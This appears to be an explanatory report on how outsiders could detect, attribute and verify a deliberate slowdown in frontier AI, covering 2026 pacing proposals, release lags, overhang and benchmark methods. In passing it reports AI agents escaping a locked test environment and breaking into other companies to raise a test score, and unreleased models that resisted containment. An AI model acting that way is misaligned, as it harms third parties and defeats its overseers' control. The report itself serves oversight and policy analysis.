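# Detecting and verifying a deliberate slowdown in AI capabilities

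## Why anyone would need to check an AI slowdown

A deliberate slowdown in AI is a decision by companies or governments to improve the most capable AI systems more slowly than they could. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress, and one of those companies, Anthropic, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Outsiders have little evidence for judging such claims, because AI development takes place inside private companies, on computers that look the same from outside whatever they are working on. Progress can also slow unintentionally, for example because of a shortage of chips or new ideas. Rival companies, foreign governments and voters may reasonably ask how anyone would know that a slowdown was real.

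In this report, the *frontier* means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. *Restraint* means deciding not to develop AI capabilities as fast as one could.

### How a frontier model is made

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for a given input. Developers start with random weights. They gather an enormous body of text, code and images, then train the model on thousands of connected, specialised chips in a data centre. During training, the model predicts the next piece of the data, and the weights are adjusted slightly to reduce the error in its prediction. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning.

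This first stage is called pretraining. In later training, the developers give the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The whole process, which often takes months, is called a *training run*. The developers then test the finished model and decide whether to keep it for their own use, sell access to it, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

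A model's capability depends on its data, its algorithms (the recipes for training) and *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train, run and research AI systems. Developers measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. For example, if a developer keeps 10,000 chips usefully busy 40% of the time for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the training run uses 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because chips are physical and FLOP can be counted, people who want to limit AI often propose limits on compute. But a better algorithm gets more capability out of the same number of operations.

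### What people asked for in 2026

Requests for a ban, a pause or pacing are easily confused. A ban forbids a certain kind of system, a pause stops development for a time, and pacing lets development continue at a chosen speed.

The earliest relevant request, the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported doing it. Turning Point USA counted more than 29,000 signatures.

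The companies' own proposals began on June 4, 2026, with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark presented evidence that AI was already speeding up AI development. Claude, Anthropic's model, had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its own software. The length of task that the best models could complete was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Favaro and Clark worried that people might lose control of AI systems if those systems came to design and build their own successors without human help, a process called *recursive self-improvement*.

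Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", along with a way to check that others had really slowed or stopped. They said Anthropic expected to hold back too if such checks existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Fortune (2026) described this as "urging an industrywide pause", which is more than they had asked for. For a pause to be credible, they wrote, several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who decides.

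An incident seven weeks later changed the mood. On July 21, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduced in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

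Because the statement was modest, people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is, or about whether the time to act had come, could all sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft for that reason. The statement had 1,224 signers at first and 1,324 by Willison's later count, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. According to a tally that thezvi passed on, which used LinkedIn for staff numbers, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

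By September some people wanted action sooner. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no company had solved the relevant safety problems well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

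On September 12 Amodei went further than the July statement and asked for slower progress now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents might do once it was more capable. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

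1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. (Anthropic committed itself to this at once.)
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

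He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that, for the third step, he ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would prohibit narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

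On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for a US law. One of them is that speed limit, which would be a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days. Amodei's essay also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is in tension with Anthropic's June promise to pause if others verifiably did. He may have meant only a pause without a verifiable agreement, and his first reason, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, fits this reading. But his other reasons, that AI brings great benefits and that people can build it safely, would count against a verified pause as well.

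The term "pacing" still has no settled definition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use it to mean controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability are created in a given jurisdiction. Three months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant in practice, so opponents could attack things its supporters did not want and supporters could claim benefits it would not bring. This vagueness is a serious problem for anyone who has to check compliance, because an inspector can only test for a breach of a definite rule.

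Even so, support was wide. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the embedding of evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, and Elon Musk also came out for slower development. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. President Trump pushed back, and ABC News described the White House as unwilling to lose its edge over China. There was also a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, since Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objected instead that slowing down is hopelessly inadequate when the danger is a precipice somewhere ahead in the fog, and that the only sane course is to stop.

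### Three separate questions

If some version of this goes ahead, an outsider would want to know three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

- *Detection* is establishing that the pace of progress has changed.
- *Attribution* is establishing why it has changed, and in particular whether anyone chose it.
- *Verification* is checking whether a party keeps a stated commitment, well enough for others to rely on it.

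Testers can detect an AI slowdown without being able to verify that it was deliberate. Suppose a company promises in January that for one year it will start no training run larger than 10²⁷ FLOP. Outside testers get access to every model the company has, including the unreleased ones, and find in December that the best is hardly better than the best of a year before. They have detected a slowdown, but they cannot tell whether the promise caused it, because chips were scarce that year. They also cannot rule out that the company broke its promise with a huge run that failed.

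If no one tests the models, inspectors can still audit the data centres and confirm that no run exceeded the limit, which means the company kept its word. But capability may have risen sharply through better algorithms, and the company may never have had enough chips to exceed the limit.

Finally, suppose the only evidence is leaked board minutes from March, in which the directors turn down a larger training run that they had the chips and money for. The minutes show a real choice to hold back, but they don't show how much progress slowed as a result or what the company did from April on.

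In its June paper, Anthropic describes detectability, the ability to notice that someone is cheating on a deal, as a lower standard than verifiability. It expects even detectability to be hard to achieve, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose inputs. "Detection" has a wider meaning here, since the pace of AI can change when there is no deal.

### Why restraint has to be visible to rivals

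Anthropic's promise was conditional, and most of the others who spoke up in 2026 also wanted companies to move together. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a company that slows alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral party to verify that everyone is slowing at once.

Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, the textbook case in which two parties would both gain by cooperating and each does better by cheating. A little algebra shows what checking can and cannot do about it. Let the ordinary race, with everyone at full speed, be worth 0 to a company. Shared restraint is worth *B* to it, holding back alone costs it *L*, and racing while the others hold back is worth *T*. If the company believes with probability *p* that its rivals are holding back, then holding back is worth *pB* −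 (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and racing is worth *pT*. Holding back is the better choice only if *B* is larger than *T* and

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B* − *T*).

With *L* = 4 and *B* − *T* = 1, the company will slow down only if it is more than 80% sure that its rivals will too. If they slow down but cannot show it, *p* does not change, so the company will not slow down in response.

In a true prisoner's dilemma, *T* is larger than *B*, so a company races even if it is certain that the others have stopped. In June, Anthropic in effect declared that *B* is larger for it, so good evidence that the others had stopped would be enough for it to stop too. Its rivals may not believe that, and *B* may not be larger for them. Checking can still help them by reducing *T*, because a company that cheats gains only a short head start if the others catch it early and go back to full speed.

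Some writers doubt that the United States needs China to slow down in return. In *America First*, mtslive raises the possibility that the US could slow down alone, arguing that no other country can produce a frontier model. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from American work, and Axios reported that Chinese models were closing the gap. Even if the US could slow down without China's restraint, American companies would still have to check one another.

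### Whether the calls are self-serving

The companies calling for restraint had a great deal to gain. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June paper. American critics openly concluded that the call was self-interested. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business, thought Anthropic was promoting its listing by getting people to talk about "an option they don't actually plan to take". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the company wanted the government to save people from the company itself.

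Karpf (2026) makes the most careful version of the charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which accepts that Amodei means what he writes. Karpf objects that Amodei's plan amounts to "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", which was then winning the race, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. A law that requires everyone to test and audit as Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic less than it would cost its competitors. Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to put off the listing, which went ahead in November.

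Defenders have responded with personal testimony. O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, vouches in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) for the sincerity of the other signers he knows. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Neither account settles much, because employees may be sincere while their company is calculating, and Amodei is judging his own record. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcements, which suggests that investors did not see them as a sacrifice, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

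A better reply is that verification would test Anthropic's June promise. An article in Lawfare described the promise as a market leader publicly offering to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably do the same. If Marcus is right that Anthropic has no intention of doing so, the lack of any means of verification protects the company from having to prove otherwise. This reply doesn't refute Karpf's argument, which is about who should do the checking. He holds that outside monitors achieve nothing unless a government requires them and can punish the violations they find.

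## What exactly has stopped when AI progress stops

A *capability plateau* is a period in which frontier capability stops rising or rises much more slowly than before. People also call it a plateau when new models stop coming out, when training runs stop growing, when researchers run short of better methods, or when public use of AI levels off. Any of these can happen without the others, and outsiders learn about some much sooner than others.

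### Who can see what, and when

The capability of released models is the easiest to watch, because anyone with an account can start testing a model the day it comes out. But a release can be partial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, which is open to everyone, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly. A tester with an ordinary account would therefore underrate the model in two of the fields that matter most for safety.

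How much of a model's capability people see also depends on money. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a 36-hour research run inside a frontier company, which used 31 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), with a $200-a-month subscription, which allows about 3 million in the same time. If a model solves harder problems when it can work for longer, most of the public never sees the best results it can produce.

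Staff know at once how capable their company's unreleased models are. Outside evaluators know when the company lets them in, and everyone else waits for the evaluators to publish. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, could run its own tests on Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (standardised tests). METR (2026) wrote up its observations on the next version, Mythos 5.2, on September 23 and published them on November 9. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, but came out almost four months later, on November 5. In it, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

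A company knows the size of a training run before it begins, and whoever supplies the chips may know too. Other people have to wait for an announcement or estimate the size from the finished model, which may be most of a year after the run started. For example, according to Parekh, Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. The public learned of the delay from Amodei on November 30, at the end of the month when the run had been due to start.

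Research into better methods is the hardest to observe. Companies publish some of it, but a company that finds a cheaper way to train has good reason to keep it secret. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with far more access than outsiders normally get. Yet according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders might never find out whether a company had stopped this kind of research or secretly continued it.

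Wide use shows up in revenue and surveys within a few months. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the revenue growth of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. These figures are a poor guide to capability, because customers could keep finding uses for existing models for years after the last new model.

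### Looking at the frontier through a delay

A simple equation connects what companies have with what the public sees. Let *I*(*t*) be the capability of the best internal model in month *t*, *P*(*t*) the capability of the best public model, and *L* the lag in months between the two. Then

*P*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − *L*).

We can estimate a realistic rate of progress using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points in 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Eight points in four months is 2 points a month. Suppose that internal capability rises at this rate and stands at 100 in month 0, and that public models lag internal ones by six months. The best public model in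 month 0 then scores 88.

| What happens in month 0 | Capability | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Internal | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 124 |
| | Public | 88 | 94 | 100 | 106 | 112 |
| Training stops | Internal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Public | 88 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Releases stop | Internal | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 124 |
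| | Public | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Training continues at half pace | Internal | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 112 |
| | Public | 88 | 94 | 100 | 103 | 106 |

If training stops, public models keep improving for six months because the company still has better models to release. If releases stop, the public sees a plateau immediately, although nothing has slowed inside the company. In practice, models also come out in steps, such as Anthropic's releases on September 1 and September 22, so an observer who sees nothing new for two months cannot yet tell a halt from an ordinary gap.

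The lag need not stay at six months, and this makes matters worse. When *L* changes over time, the equation gives

public pace = (internal pace *L* months ago) × (1 − the rate at which *L* grows).

If the lag grows by half a month every month, public progress halves even though the company has not slowed down internally. If releases stop completely, the lag grows by one month every month. A company can also hide a slowdown by shortening the lag. In the bottom rows of the table, training continues at half pace and internal capability reaches 112 in month 12, the level public capability would have reached that month without the slowdown. So a company that halved its real pace could keep its public models on the old trend for a year by gradually cutting its lag from six months to zero.

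### A slower rate or a frozen level

Pacing as Amodei describes it would slow progress without stopping it, and he warned in September that "Progress will still seem fast". In the table, halving the pace leaves the best public model 3 points below the old trend after nine months and 6 points below after twelve. An observer could easily attribute that gap to one disappointing model.

A claim to have slowed down also needs a baseline. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If Anthropic now halved its pace, it could truthfully claim to have slowed down, but its models would still be improving at about 0.95 times the earlier rate, roughly as fast as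 in 2024 and most of 2025.

The measured acceleration also depends on which companies are included. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### How large the hidden gap is

In late November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models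 for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but public events leave no real doubt that the companies had better models than they were selling. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems, and unreleased models had carried out the Hugging Face break-in. These events are much weaker evidence of how much better the unreleased models were.

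Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* gives the best available number, based on a METR chart of Anthropic's internal and public models. From late February to late September 2026, the gap between the two averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's index, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable. If that index has the same scale as Epoch's, 5 points is about two and a half months of progress at 2 points a month, well short of the six months in the table. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because the chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, and a small team would have had it earlier. The period averaged also ends two months before Mills's report.

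Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, gives two good reasons to expect the gap to widen. First, when progress speeds up, the same lag in months hides more capability. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates, a lag of two and a half months hides as much as nearly five months did before. Second, Patel expects the lag itself to grow. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for tasks such as designing slides, none of which helps it build the next model.

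Keeping a model private for a while can also give a company an advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that before its general release, the model Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage. Productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave Mills similar-sounding answers, but they described different kinds of slowdown. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, which would lengthen the lag before release without slowing internal progress. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to delays in pretraining, which would slow internal progress.

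### Overhang

Even if training stops, factories keep making chips, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and companies keep collecting data, so capability could jump when training resumes. *Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts essay from the GPT-4 era, defines *overhang* as how much leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capability if they wanted to and were allowed to. It suggests measuring overhang in factors of ten of training compute.

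Suppose that each year the number of chips a company can use in one run increases fourfold, and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective. After a two-year freeze, the company could start a run with 4² × 3² = 144 times the effective compute of its last one, an overhang of just over two orders of magnitude.

Opponents of a freeze use overhang in an argument that runs roughly as follows.

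1. Chips, algorithms and data keep accumulating while training is frozen.
2. A company can turn them into capability quickly, without working its way up through runs of intermediate size.
3. The freeze will end suddenly.
4. Capability will therefore jump, and make up much of the lost ground in a short time.
5. A jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over years, because people have less time to prepare at each level.

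How fast the inputs accumulate depends partly on AI progress itself. New models bring in revenue, investment, talent and data, and AI Impacts expects a freeze to weaken these feedback loops. Some algorithmic improvements also appear only at larger scale, so researchers would not find them during the freeze. If the freeze stopped algorithmic progress altogether, the factor of 144 would fall to 16. But AI now does much of the research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain. Existing models would keep helping researchers during a freeze on training, so better algorithms may accumulate faster than AI Impacts had reason to expect.

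The main question is how quickly a company could catch up after a pause. AI Impacts compares two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a company that resumes training jumps to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year freeze delays everything by two years. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but says it doesn't know where. One reason to doubt a full catch-up is that developers learn by doing. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP will go better for a company that did one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before.

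A freeze need not end suddenly either. A government could raise a ceiling on training compute in small steps, and the overhang beneath a ceiling does no harm as long as the ceiling stays in place and nobody can evade it. But a ceiling could also disappear suddenly if the law expired, a court struck it down, or a rival country's breakthrough frightened the government into repealing it.

Even if a jump is likely, a freeze could be worthwhile because of what people do with the time. AI Impacts thinks that time is most valuable close to the dangerous levels of capability, when safety researchers have powerful models to study. Amodei makes a similar argument in his September essay. He argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".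 On this view, a freeze now would be more useful than an earlier one, but a jump at the end of it would also pass through more dangerous levels of capability.

The argument is strongest against a fixed ceiling on training compute with a fixed end date. It is much weaker against measures that make chips scarcer or slow the spread of ideas, since those reduce the accumulation. A halt in releases produces a different kind of jump. If the company in the table released its best model after a year without releases, public capability would go from 88 to 124 in a day, though its own staff would have seen steady progress throughout.

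### Three hard cases

If a company keeps training models but releases none, its public models stop improving, but the company has not slowed down, because the frontier includes unreleased systems. It may even speed up, as OpenAI did while only it had access to Astra. According to Parekh, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. This helps only in part, because the model can stay secret throughout the waiting period. Patel wants companies to release each model at least 90 days before they use it to build a successor, so that outsiders would have seen every model that was doing AI research. One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company would be even less justified in trusting such a model to build the next one.

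A company might instead stop its large training runs but keep improving its existing models. The size of its runs would level off, and it may be keeping a promise about FLOP, while its models still become more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 suggests how far such improvement might go. Opus 5.5, an upgrade to Opus 5, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out as the company's most capable model. The example is only suggestive, since an upgrade can involve a great deal of training. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. A commitment that covers only pretraining would let companies continue that stage at full speed.

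Finally, a company may really slow down while its rivals do not. The leading company sets the frontier. If the leader stops at 100 points and the next company is 8 points behind and gaining 2 a month, the frontier stays flat for four months and then rises again. If the company that stops was not in the lead, the frontier does not flatten.

Estimates of how soon followers could make up for a leader's halt depend on how their lag is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. In the spring, *how far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. All these comparisons use released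 models, and Epoch AI warns that its figure probably understates the true gap whenever closed companies have better models they haven't released. Followers may also slow down when the leader does, as Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese companies to do. Amodei concedes the converse in his November essay, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

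## Measuring capability well enough to see a change of pace

A slowdown is a change in a rate, so outsiders can detect one only with scores that stay comparable across many models and many months. Most AI tests are instead designed to rank current models.

### From single benchmarks to a combined index

A model's score on a benchmark is usually the percentage of problems it gets right. Percentages rank models well enough, but the same improvement in ability adds fewer points near the top of the scale. Suppose a better model has twice the odds of solving any given problem. That raises a score of 50% to 67%, but a score of 97.6% only to 98.8%, a gain of about half a problem on a 50-problem test.

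When Epoch AI released Tier 4, the top level of its FrontierMath collection of hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. From then on, Tier 4 scores would plateau whether or not AI companies slowed down. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly report on AI, found that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

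Epoch AI's index gets round this by combining many benchmarks. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each test item *j* has a difficulty *b*ⱼ and a steepness *a*ⱼ. The probability that the model gets the item right is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))).

A computer searches for the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. When a benchmark saturates, a harder one can replace it, and models tested on both place the two benchmarks on the same scale. The unit is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

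One drawback is that adding new scores changes old ones. Between two of Epoch AI's datasets, GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1, which put GPT-5.2 ahead although neither model had changed. Anyone who compares scores recorded last year with scores recorded this year will mix real progress with these revisions.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR wanted a unit that people could understand without having seen the tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR calculates the time horizon in four steps.

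1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current set has 228.
2. Professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four times per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure.
3. The model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run commands and use tools.
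4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a time horizon of four hours and, for illustration, β = 0.6. Doubling the task to eight hours lowers the left-hand side from 0 to −0.6, which is a success rate of 35%. For a success rate of 80% the left-hand side has to be 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter, or about 48 minutes.

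A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people four hours, which doesn't mean it can be trusted with half a day's work. The four hours are the time people need, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

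### The latest values

METR's published doubling times for the 50% horizon vary a good deal with the period and the tasks. The figures below come from its January 2026 release, when it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
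| Since 2023 | Expanded | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| Since 2024 | Expanded | 89 days | not given |

By October, the figure for models since 2023 was 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The horizons themselves are much less certain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, from ten weeks later, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than fifteen months of progress at 129 days per doubling. The last point METR added to this series, in May 2026, was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Globaia gives the top of the chart as roughly 17 hours, and METR warns that anything above 16 hours is unreliable.

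On November 20, METR published a successor, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). It included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

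Epoch AI's index is a steadier measure. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and the line rises by 14 points a year. The last of those models, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Fourteen points a year is about 1.2 a month, well below the 2 a month implied by Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models. At the slower rate, the 5-point gap between Anthropic's internal and public models equals about four months of progress rather than two and a half.

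### Errors that look like a change of pace

An error that changes every model's time horizon by the same proportion doesn't change the doubling time. If METR's human timings are all 30% too long, for example, every horizon is also 30% too long, and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. Some of the changes moved the horizons by up to a factor of 2.3, but all of them moved the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that grows or shrinks as models improve can distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler describes one that only METR's own data could rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

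Long tasks are also hard to time, because skilled people must be paid to spend days on each one and many attempts fail. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks in METR's expanded set that take eight hours or more. As models improve, their time horizons therefore depend more and more on guesses about how long a small number of tasks take.

The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty for AI of each of the 228 tasks and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4, whose horizon was under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was about an hour. If their ability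 had grown at a constant rate, horizons would have risen quickly and then slowed, and the slowdown would have come entirely from the choice of tasks.

Replacing the tasks has a similar effect. When METR moved to the larger set, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, a difference equivalent to nearly three months of progress, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Together with a somewhat different selection of models, the new tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Testing old and new models on the same tasks would avoid this problem, but METR could do so for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

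Scores also depend on how much computing a tester lets a model use. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computing on each problem, on the same day. They scored 158.7 and 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, a difference equal to two and a half months of progress. If a testing organisation with a shrinking budget stopped paying for the Pro versions, it would record an apparent slowdown of that size. Test software can also affect scores. METR measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 122 minutes with its old software and 164 with the new, although the difference is within the margin of error.

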